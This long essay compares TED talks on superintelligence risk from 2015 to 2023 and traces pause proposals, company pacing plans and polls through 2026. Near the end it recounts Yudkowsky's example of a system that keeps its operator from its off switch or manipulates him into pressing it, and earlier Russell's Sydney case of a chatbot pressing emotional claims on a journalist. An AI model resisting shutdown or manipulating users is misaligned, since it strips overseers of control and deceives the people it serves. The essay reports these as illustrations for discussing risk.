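Yudkowsky told his audience that he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international coalition to ban large AI training runs. It would track every sale of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and monitor every data centre. If a country outside the coalition had an unmonitored data centre, he said, governments should be "willing to risk a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy it. He said he didn't expect this to happen and that he expected everyone to die.

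After the talk, Anderson said some people in AI feared Yudkowsky would advocate extreme measures, and asked whether he drew a line anywhere. Yudkowsky answered that stopping AI requires states and international agreements. He hadn't proposed that individuals use violence, and said the decisive argument against it was that it wouldn't work. So he accepted a risk of war between states but rejected attacks by private citizens. A moral objection would have been more reassuring, because a practical one wouldn't deter someone who thinks they have found an attack that would work.

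Yudkowsky also said that all international agreements tend to rest ultimately on force, against both countries that sign them and countries that don't. One reader of the transcript called this false, writing that countless agreements on trade, climate and nuclear disarmament have no force behind them. The reader argued that countries keep these agreements because they want good relations and expect others to respond in kind if they cheat.

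That is true of most treaties, but other countries can respond in kind only if they are still able to act after the violation. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect tariffs next year. If a country breaks an AI ban and builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, nobody will be left to respond. If the superintelligence obeys its owners, the country may be too strong to punish.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. States have limited their spread mostly through inspections, security guarantees and sanctions. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. All three target countries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which didn't authorise any of these attacks. The attacks show that governments sometimes use force when they fear a technology enough.

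A ban would need less force if governments agreed about the danger. In an interview that Madhav summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tegmark called the competition a "suicide race" instead of an arms race, because nobody would win it. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a government values keeping a ban at 100, breaking it and winning safely at 150, and a catastrophe at 0. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at d, breaking the ban is worth:

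150 × (1 − d)

This is more than 100 only if d is below a third. A government that puts the risk at 10% will want to cheat, while one that puts it at 50% won't, even if nobody threatens it. But if the government suspects that a rival is cheating, keeping the ban is worth less than 100, and it may cheat as well. Reliable monitoring would therefore reduce the need for force.

### Whether there is a brake

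All of this assumes that people can stop AI or slow it down. Harris said that the train had left the station and "there's no brake to pull". He thought that only a catastrophe could halt AI permanently, for "generation after generation". But his argument doesn't rule out a ten-year delay, which could greatly affect whether safety research finishes in time.

A better argument against any brake starts from competition. Harris said that winning this race would mean winning the world, as long as the winner didn't destroy it in the next moment. Each company or government then has a reason to continue even if it would prefer everyone to stop. Building AI also gets cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would,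 after t months, take:

100,000 × 2<sup>−t/8</sup>

After four years that is about 1,600 chips, which would be far easier to hide. Brockman's argument at TED2023 also applies, because if chips and methods improve during a pause, whoever starts again will make a bigger jump.

However, the largest models depend on equipment that is hard to hide. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. Governments could register chips at the factory and inspect the sites where they end up. A ban on large training runs would also slow the search for cheaper methods, because researchers need to train models to find out which methods work at scale. Epoch AI's estimate comes from years without such a ban.

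There is some historical precedent for holding back a profitable technology. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an interview from 2025, Tegmark answered the claim that people will build anything profitable by pointing to human cloning. He said it could have made someone a lot of money, but scientists and the public found it disgusting, and people don't meet human clones on the street. The example disproves the general claim, but cloning was easier to give up than AI would be, because a clone would take about twenty years to grow up, whereas AI is already useful to its owners, including armies.

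In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused some gene-splicing experiments, and they began resuming them the next year after agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar in California. This pause is closer to what Tegmark wanted. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and no company was yet making money from them.

### From the pause letter to the 2025 statement

The open letter of March 2023, signed by more than 30,000 people, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tegmark complained that many headlines missed the limits of its request. It called on companies to step back from ever-larger models that nobody understood, and on researchers to make existing systems safer and more reliable. Marcus endorsed the letter despite some concerns about the details.

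No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he criticised the letter, and OpenAI kept extending what GPT-4 could do. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order resembled the registration that Tegmark wanted, but it didn't stop anyone from training a model. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

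In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Several Nobel laureates signed. A company could have obeyed the 2023 letter by waiting six months, but this ban would end only when its conditions were met. The ban was also narrower, because it would have allowed models more powerful than GPT-4 that weren't superintelligent. Companies went on building more capable models.

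### The companies' proposals of 2026

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would also keep the leader in front.

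In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, which would close the gap in Marcus's safety cases. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block a model's training or release. Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. He hoped this would prevent AI systems from designing better ones without human involvement.

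Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
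| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thought the first was slightly too low. But they show why it matters what people pause. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks, so the estimated delay is much shorter than the pause itself.

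Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, it has great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

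They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a national delay of six weeks would use up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. If safety takes many years, as Lifland expects, the lead is far too short and the United States needs China's agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also criticised Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field, arguing that a company that races to set an example encourages others to race too.

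On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman and Brockman's plan would allow superintelligence in stages, whereas Tegmark would have refused to license it until people were certain of the safeguards.

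Limits like these require a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Lifland saw a similar difficulty in Amodei's plan, since the science of assessing AI risks is so immature that officials would have to make contested judgement calls when deciding whether to block a model. He still preferred relying on officials to trusting the companies.

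### Washington and Beijing

Companies can refuse voluntary limits, and by late 2026 the American government was still reluctant to impose binding ones. In September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Two months later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

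Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supported three bills before Congress to tighten controls on chips, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, the act would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location. Its purpose was to keep chips from reaching China illegally, but Yudkowsky's ban would need the same kind of tracking.

China's planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, November 2026). The essay doesn't commit the government to limiting its own developers, but a government that believed the warning would have less reason to cheat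 on an agreement.

Trump had also left some room for an agreement with China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Strict American guardrails are much more likely to meet that condition if China adopts similar ones, which is why Lifland wanted to negotiate.

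## Did the audience already take the risk seriously?

Bostrom and Harris spent much of their time on listeners who thought dangerous superintelligence existed only in films, and so wouldn't give anything up to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Tegmark spent far less time on such listeners in 2023. One reason may be that, because of ChatGPT, many people already believed AI was powerful. There is much less evidence that they accepted the argument for why it might kill them.

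### Answering the charge of science fiction

Bostrom began by admitting that some people find his subject "science fiction-y, far out there, crazy". He replied that the present is strange too. According to the subtitles on Amara, he showed a graph of the world's economic output over the past 10,000 years and called it "a curious shape for a normal condition". Output barely grew for most of that time and then shot up. The graph is a good answer to anyone who assumes the future will look like the present, though it doesn't make any particular change more likely. Bostrom used the first half of his sixteen-minute talk to argue that a superintelligence was possible and would be powerful, and he asked what it would want only after eight and a half minutes.

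Harris suspected that the danger seemed "far-fetched to many of you", and offered his three assumptions to anyone who doubted that superintelligence was possible. But he was more worried about people who believed him and enjoyed the idea. If he had told them that their grandchildren would probably starve, he said, nobody would have thought, "I like this TED Talk." But death by science fiction, he said, is fun. Harris admitted that he couldn't feel suitably afraid either. He treated belief in the danger and worry about it as separate problems, and offered an argument only for belief.

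By 2017 Russell expected his listeners to have heard the warning already. He opened with Lee Sedol's defeat at Go, then asked why people were saying that AI might end the human race, and whether it was "just Elon Musk and Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking". To counter the suspicion that this was a celebrity fad, he quoted Turing, who said in 1951 that people should feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines under control. The quotation shows that the unease is old, but it is about humility rather than extinction. In another lecture that year, Turing went further and said that people should expect machines to take control eventually, a prediction Tegmark used at TED AI.

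Some celebrities were already worried about AI risk by 2015. That year, The New Yorker reported that Bostrom had become a sage to Silicon Valley's elite. Gates had recommended *Superintelligence*, and Musk had tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The people who said there was no problem tended to work in AI. TED attracts many people from the technology industry, so some of Bostrom's audience probably took the risk seriously before his talk.

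### Starting from the news

Yudkowsky began with what his listeners already knew. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him saying, "You've heard that things are moving fast in artificial intelligence," and joking that they were moving so fast that TED had invited him on Friday. He did not spend any of the talk arguing that superintelligence was possible.

Yudkowsky also put the burden of proof on the optimists, whereas Bostrom had tried to show that a good outcome wouldn't happen automatically. Yudkowsky said there was no scientific consensus on how things would go well, and no real engineering plan for survival that he could criticise. He thought that even with 20 minutes and months to prepare, he couldn't have refuted every hopeful idea people come up with. Asking for a plan is reasonable if the listener agrees that superintelligent AI is coming, but a listener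 who thinks it's impossible will see no need for one.

Yudkowsky complained that some leaders of AI companies had spent a decade joking that their work might kill everyone, without denying it. Six months later, Tegmark quoted such leaders in support of his argument. Sam Altman had said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei had put the risk at 10% to 25%. Tegmark presented Amodei's estimate as the risk of extinction, but Amodei had been talking about the broader risk of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had also signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

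This removed the sceptics' best argument from authority, which was that the people who build AI weren't worried about it. It didn't prove that the company heads were right, and a listener could also suspect them of advertising, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

Tegmark still had to answer people who questioned whether language models understand anything, so he described research that had found a map of the world inside Llama 2, a model from Meta. He also spoke to people who had gone from thinking AGI was decades away to thinking it was inevitable. More evidence of danger wouldn't move them to act, because they may already accept the danger and see no point in acting, so Tegmark offered them a way to keep AI under control.

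The mistaken idea that AI risk means hostile robots lasted through both waves. Bostrom complained that every newspaper article about the future of AI used the same picture, and asked his audience to forget Hollywood's version of the danger. Harris said that the likely danger wasn't "armies of malicious robots". In 2023 Yudkowsky still told his audience that he didn't expect marching robots with glowing red eyes.

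### The room in Vancouver

TED2023's audience had a day of AI content before the main AI session. Axios' *Postcard from an AI-centric TED* reports that the conference opened on Monday with an AI-infused opera. Tom Graham, whose company Metaphysic makes deepfakes, then spoke on stage while the screens showed him with Chris Anderson's voice and, eventually, Anderson's face. "Worried is the right instinct for everybody to have," Graham said. He was talking about people losing the ability to tell what is real, a concern separate from superintelligence.

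Anderson set a serious tone on Tuesday morning. In MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, he compares AI's importance to that of the internet and calls it the most important conversation the audience would have. After Brockman's demonstration, he called it amazing but really scary. According to MediaPost, TED had invited Yudkowsky at the last minute to add an even more urgent voice. The organisers had already booked two critics of AI, Choi and Marcus, but apparently didn't find them alarming enough. This is good evidence that TED's staff took the risk seriously, but not that the audience did.

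The best evidence about the audience's views is a show of hands that day. Most people raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and most also did when asked whether they were scared. Axios called this "enthusiastic ambivalence". Nobody asked what they were scared of, so the show of hands can't distinguish fear of extinction from fear of deepfakes or unemployment.

The day after Yudkowsky spoke, about 150 people attended a private dinner about AI, which Tim Leberecht describes for House of Beautiful Business. When the host asked who was "only concerned", one man raised his hand. Half the room said they were "only excited". Leberecht, who was sitting next to the man, told him, "now I'm only concerned, too."

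These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone with mixed feelings would have raised a hand twice in the hall and not at all at dinner. But if half the dinner guests were only excited, at most half could have been at all concerned, whereas most of the audience in the hall was. The dinner may have attracted people who invest in AI or build it, and guests may have found it awkward to admit to fear in front of so many enthusiasts. Either way, many influential people were unafraid after Yudkowsky's talk, assuming they had heard it.

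The wider public was much less enthusiastic about AI. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned than excited.

### Laughter and applause

In the recording of Yudkowsky's talk, the audience laughs at several points, and many people stand at the end. Viewers disagreed about what the laughter meant.

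Some viewers thought the laughter was nervous. One argued that people laugh at a threat when it is too worrying to ignore but they don't want to act on it, because laughing makes it seem ridiculous. The laughter reminded another of *The Fire Raisers*, Max Frisch's play about a man who lets arsonists stay in his attic. If these viewers were right, the audience partly believed Yudkowsky and was trying not to.

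Others thought the audience was laughing at Yudkowsky's jokes. The line about Friday was clearly a joke. He didn't pause for laughs as a practised speaker would, so the laughter may have seemed out of place. He got another laugh during the questions by pulling a stupid face as he agreed that AIs would be smarter than him.

Earlier talks support the simpler explanation, at least for some of the laughs. The transcripts mark seven bursts of laughter during Harris's talk and fourteen during Russell's. Both speakers wanted those laughs, and nobody takes them as evidence that the audience rejected the argument. In the 2023 session, MediaPost also reported nervous laughter at Brockman's remark about Viagra spam. TED audiences laugh a lot, so the laughter during Yudkowsky's talk is weak evidence of whether they took him seriously.

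The standing ovation is slightly better evidence, but people can stand for a speaker without agreeing with him. Cool Hunting reports that a handful of people stood for Brockman, whose company was training the kind of model that Yudkowsky wanted to ban. More people seem to have stood for Yudkowsky. One viewer thought they were responding to his sincerity, since he spoke bluntly, showed his feelings and didn't appear to be after status. If so, the ovation doesn't show that they agreed with him.

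### What listeners took away

Even viewers who agreed with Yudkowsky said he had assumed too much prior knowledge. One thought he had spent so long talking to people who knew his arguments that he had lost touch with what everyone else knew. This viewer wrote that Yudkowsky should have repeated the basics, such as why an AI would want resources.

Anderson's questions suggest the same thing. He asked how an AI could do so much harm and why it would want to, both of which Bostrom had covered at TED eight years earlier. Anderson presumably knew the usual answers, since he had questioned Russell in 2017 and told him, "I really, really hope you figure this out for us." He was probably asking on the audience's behalf, which would mean he thought they needed to hear the answers.

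Axios and MediaPost captured the main point of Yudkowsky's talk, both quoting him as saying that people wouldn't get to learn from their mistakes and try again. Other accounts replaced that point with more familiar risks. In Cool Hunting's summary, he warns about biological and chemical weapons, the manipulation of governments and false information, which makes him sound a lot like Marcus.

VC Cafe (2023), a blog by an investor who attended, called Yudkowsky's talk perhaps the most controversial of the conference. It reported his message as "could probably kill us all", when he had said that he expected superintelligent AI to do so. The blog listed AI weapons, fake news and copyright among the other risks, and the investor came away with a sense that the industry should agree on an ethical code and help regulators set some limits. He found the warning scary, but he probably hadn't accepted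 the argument, because an ethical code written by the industry is a strange response to the claim that the industry is about to kill everyone.

### The same question in 2015 and 2023

Polls can measure whether people have heard of AI separately from whether they worry about it. Monmouth University interviewed 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, soon after Bostrom spoke and before his talk was online. Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults many of the same questions in the last week of January 2023.

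| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| Very worried that AI could threaten human existence | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried about this | 28% | 30% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 11% | 9% |

The share of people who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence rose from 44% to 55%. This 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the polls' margins of error, 3.1 and 5.7 points, combine to about 6.5 points. The second poll came two months after the release of ChatGPT but before GPT-4, the pause letter and TED2023, so none of those caused the rise. The polls were nearly eight years apart, so much of the rise could have happened before ChatGPT.

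In the 2015 poll, worry barely depended on how much people had heard, so it is doubtful that people worried more because they had heard more.

| Had heard about recent developments | Share of adults, 2015 | Share of adults, 2023 | Worried about human existence, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 12% | 35% | 44% |
| A little | 53% | 52% | 42% |
| Nothing | 35% | 13% | 47% |

Suppose each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015, and only the sizes of the groups had changed. Total worry in 2023 would have been:

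0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47 ≈ 43%

That is slightly lower than in 2015 and 12 points below the real figure. People who had heard the same amount about AI must have become more worried on average. They may have been hearing different things about it, or they may have seen what the new chatbots could do.

The 2015 poll also helps explain why Bostrom and Harris put so much effort into answering doubts. Only 28% of college graduates were worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 54% of people with no education beyond high school. People who relied heavily on technology worried less than people who didn't use it. TED audiences include many graduates and heavy users of technology, so they were probably less worried than the country as a whole.

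Yudkowsky ended his talk by saying he had heard that people outside the tech industry were getting the point faster than people inside it. He had said much the same to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few weeks earlier, citing what friends kept telling him. The poll gives this some support, but we can't tell from it whether people outside the industry had understood his point or just distrusted technology more. People without a college education were also more likely to expect AI to hurt jobs and the quality of life.

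### Worry without the argument

People can worry about AI without thinking it is likely to kill anyone. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

To accept the speakers' argument, an audience has to agree that machines will probably become smarter than people and that this could well be fatal. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) compared random samples of American adults from 2021 and 2023 and found that the 2023 sample was more confident in what AI can do. That made it easier for speakers in 2023 to take superintelligence for granted.

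Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, the day TED told Yudkowsky that it needed him. About two thirds thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Only about a fifth thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and about a tenth within ten years. So most people who agreed with Yudkowsky's starting point didn't accept his conclusion.

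Worry doesn't reliably lead people to support a remedy either. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, adults under 35 were the least worried about AI threatening human existence, at 46%, but 76% of them wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Adults 55 and over were the most worried, at 61%, yet slightly less than half of adults 35 and over wanted the agency. Politics probably explains part of this, since Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to support the agency.

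By 2025 concern had levelled off, even though AI had improved a great deal. Pew repeated its question that June and found 50% of American adults more concerned than excited, about the same as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so its results can't be compared directly with Monmouth's.

Tegmark told a Lisbon conference in November 2025 that the public was on his side. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-written summary of his talk, reports him saying that 95% of Americans prefer AI tools that solve problems to a superintelligence that could make people obsolete. The number probably comes from a survey that his Future of Life Institute had published the month before. Only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, but the other 95% had not necessarily chosen tools over superintelligence. A more useful result is that 64% thought nobody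 should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. They could have feared extinction, but they could also have feared for their jobs or distrusted the companies.

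## Did the speakers change their minds, or did TED invite different people?

TED could have made its talks more alarming by inviting more alarmed people, even if nobody had changed their mind. One way to check is to compare what each speaker said in different years, including outside TED.

| Speaker | Years compared | Argument | Date | Remedy | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2018 and 2023 | Same | From decades to a few years | From safety research to a pause in the race to superintelligence | More urgent, still hopeful |
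| Russell | 2017 and 2023 | Same, plus a new worry about language models | None of his own | From better design to regulation as well | More urgent |
| Bostrom | 2015 and 2019–2026 | Same on the danger, more on the cost of waiting | From "nobody really knows" to possibly very soon | From research in advance to research and a short pause | More worried about overreaction |
| Yudkowsky | 2016–2017 and 2023 | From goals people write to goals training produces | None | From research to a worldwide ban | From worried to almost hopeless |
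| Harris | 2016 and since 2023 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Still concerned |

### Tegmark's two talks

Tegmark is the best test, because he spoke about superintelligence at TED in both April 2018 and October 2023. His case for the danger hardly changed. In the earlier talk, he said that people have usually learned to manage technology from their mistakes, as when they invented the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. He called this "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI, because people might get only one chance. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning about a first critical try five years later. Tegmark also said that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter and had different goals, not because they hated rhinos, which is similar to Harris's point about ants.

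His remedy did change. In 2018 he picked three principles from a list that more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed: ban autonomous weapons, share the wealth AI creates, and spend much more on safety research. Of these, only the weapons ban would have restricted what people could build. By 2023 he wanted companies to pause the race to superintelligence.

Tegmark began his 2023 talk by admitting that he had been wrong, but he didn't take back his earlier warning. He said things had gone even worse than he expected, with AI improving much faster than he had thought it would and governments letting AI companies get this far without meaningful regulation.

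He already held this view five months before ChatGPT came out, when he called AI's current path "the worst-case scenario" in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2022). He had hoped that powerful AI would be harder to build, which would leave more time for safety research, and that people would understand how it worked.

Tegmark gave the example of asking an AI for the capital of the state east of the one that has "this mountain with the faces on it". The mountain is Mount Rushmore in South Dakota, so the answer is Saint Paul, Minnesota. Seven years earlier, he said, many researchers would have thought an AI couldn't answer this without fundamental breakthroughs. Developers had achieved it mostly by adding data and computing power to networks that nobody understood. So he changed his mind because of AI's progress rather than the public mood of 2023.

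Tegmark's goal changed too. In 2018 he hoped for an AGI that shared human values, and credited the idea to Yudkowsky, who had called it "friendly AI". He also said that refusing to go far beyond today's technology would be "suicide from a cosmic perspective", since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually kill everyone. By November 2024, according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*, he was calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and wanted people to build narrower tools instead. The two views are consistent if narrow tools could deflect an asteroid, but he was no longer aiming for friendly AGI.

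He also cited different polls. In 2018 he told TED that most people in a poll he had helped run wanted superintelligence, while in 2025 Web Summit reported him saying that 95% of Americans preferred tools. The first poll may have attracted people who already liked the idea of superintelligence.

Tegmark's tone changed least. In an essay for NPR, Tegmark (2017) complained that visions of the future are almost all dystopian. He compared humanity to a student who, asked where she sees herself in the future, replies "perhaps in a cancer ward, or in jail". He made much the same comparison in 2022, and in 2024 he still called himself an optimist.

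### Russell before the Senate

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) repeated much of his TED talk to a subcommittee that July. He still traced the risk to machines with fixed objectives and used King Midas to explain why. But he had a new worry, that language models may pick up goals nobody gave them.

Russell reasoned that people write for a purpose, such as winning an argument or persuading somebody to marry them. A model that learns to imitate their words may learn to pursue the same purposes. His example was Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes.

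One of Russell's reasons for optimism in 2017 was that machines would learn what people want by reading everything people have written. He also said that a robot should learn from people's behaviour without copying it. Developers train language models to copy it, which complicates his reason for optimism.

Russell gave no date of his own in either year. He told the senators that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than people had estimated. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had previously estimated 30 to 50 years or more, and now estimated between 5 and 20. Russell himself doubted that larger models would be enough, and thought AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. He listed language models' inability to deliberate for long before answering as one weakness. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that could deliberate for long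 before answering.

Russell explained his caution about dates with a story from 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Seven years earlier, Thornhill (2016) had quoted Russell using the same story in the *Financial Times* article *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?*

His remedies changed most. In 2017 he trusted that commercial incentives would lead companies to get people's preferences right. In 2023 he wanted the government to license AI providers, create a new agency and remove unsafe systems from the market. He still recommended research on machines that learn human preferences, but admitted that such designs were far from ready to be made mandatory.

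Russell also wanted every provider to have a reliable way of shutting down its system and all copies of it. He had rejected a similar-sounding hard-wired off switch on stage because he objected to a machine that obeys any human. Under this proposal, the provider would be responsible for using the switch.

Some of this difference comes from the occasion, because the hearing was about regulation and his TED talk was about designing safer machines. He already wanted some legal limits in 2017. That November he helped Tegmark's institute release *Slaughterbots*, a film campaigning against autonomous weapons, a subject he hadn't mentioned at TED in April. But he signed the pause letter in 2023, six years after dismissing the idea of stopping AI, so his view of the remedy probably did change.

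### Bostrom's fear of too much fear

Bostrom returned to TED in April 2019 for a conversation with Anderson. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom (2019) compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. AGI was one candidate, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and swarms of tiny killer drones.

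One kind of black ball would make mass destruction easy. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but until physicists worked this out, nobody could have ruled out making a bomb by baking sand in a microwave. Another kind would give governments a reason to strike first. A third would lead billions of people to each do a little harm, as with global warming.

He considered four responses. He thought a general halt to technology was neither feasible nor desirable, though he would slow a few things, such as bioweapons. Persuading or locking up dangerous people wouldn't be enough either. In the subtitles on Amara, he guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. That makes sense, because it takes only one. If an average of n people would use the technology, each acting independently, the chance that at least one does is:

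1 − e<sup>−n</sup>

This is 99% when n is 5, and still 92% when n is 2.5.

The other two responses were to monitor everyone all the time and to create some form of global governance, and Bostrom stressed that both carried massive risks. Yudkowsky's ban would need monitoring and global governance too, on a smaller scale. But Bostrom wanted protection against any black ball, not a way to stop AI. When Anderson asked him how likely it was that humanity was doomed, Bostrom called himself "a frightened optimist".

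In November 2023 Bostrom told UnHerd that no clear barrier ruled out AGI within a year or two, though he didn't call that the most likely outcome. He wanted people to be slightly more concerned than they were, but he had begun to worry that they would become too concerned. He thought it possible, though still unlikely, that AI would become so stigmatised that governments banned it permanently.

The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented Bostrom's remarks as an admission that people like him were going too far, though it also noted that he thought concern was still too low. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a reply quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, agreed that people might go too far but thought they were much more likely to do too little.

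Bostrom's worry about overshooting was new, but he had given his reasons for it years earlier. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he concluded that people should build superintelligence carefully but as soon as possible, partly because a friendly one could protect them from other dangerous technologies. He later repeated that reason to UnHerd. In 2016 he told Thornhill that it would be "a tragedy" if nobody ever developed superintelligence, and that regulation would be premature.

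Suppose, for illustration, that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction. If AI comes last, people have a 73% chance of surviving all three (0.9<sup>3</sup>). If AI comes first and removes the other two risks, the chance is 90%. But if hurrying raises the risk from AI to 30%, the chance falls to 70%, which is worse than if AI had come last. Bostrom admitted that people need time to prepare.

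He went further in 2026. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

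(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. If people in the model can wait while AI gets safer, the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and its result depends on that choice. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. About 7% of people would die while waiting, so somebody alive today has an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome without the delay and about 79% with it. Future generations lose nothing by waiting, so for them the delay raises the chance from 80% to 85%. In an earlier paper, from 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this wider point of view. When he posted the newer paper online, he warned that it left out important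 considerations and that he might never write the wider analysis.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent, although he named Bostrom as a major influence. Bostrom may not have changed his mind about the danger, but in public he now gives far more weight to what would be lost by waiting, while TED's talks moved towards stopping AI development.

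### Yudkowsky and Harris

In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a lecture at Stanford called *The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. His example was the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. It won't stop when the cauldron looks full, because more water might raise the probability that it is full from 99.99% to 99.999%. It will also keep Mickey away from its off switch. If he gives it points for switching off, it may try to make him press the switch. Yudkowsky presented problems like these as ones that researchers could start working on.

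In 2023 he talked about systems that acquire their goals in training, without anyone writing them down. Russell's argument had moved in the same direction, probably for the same reason, since developers had built language models instead of machines with explicit goals.

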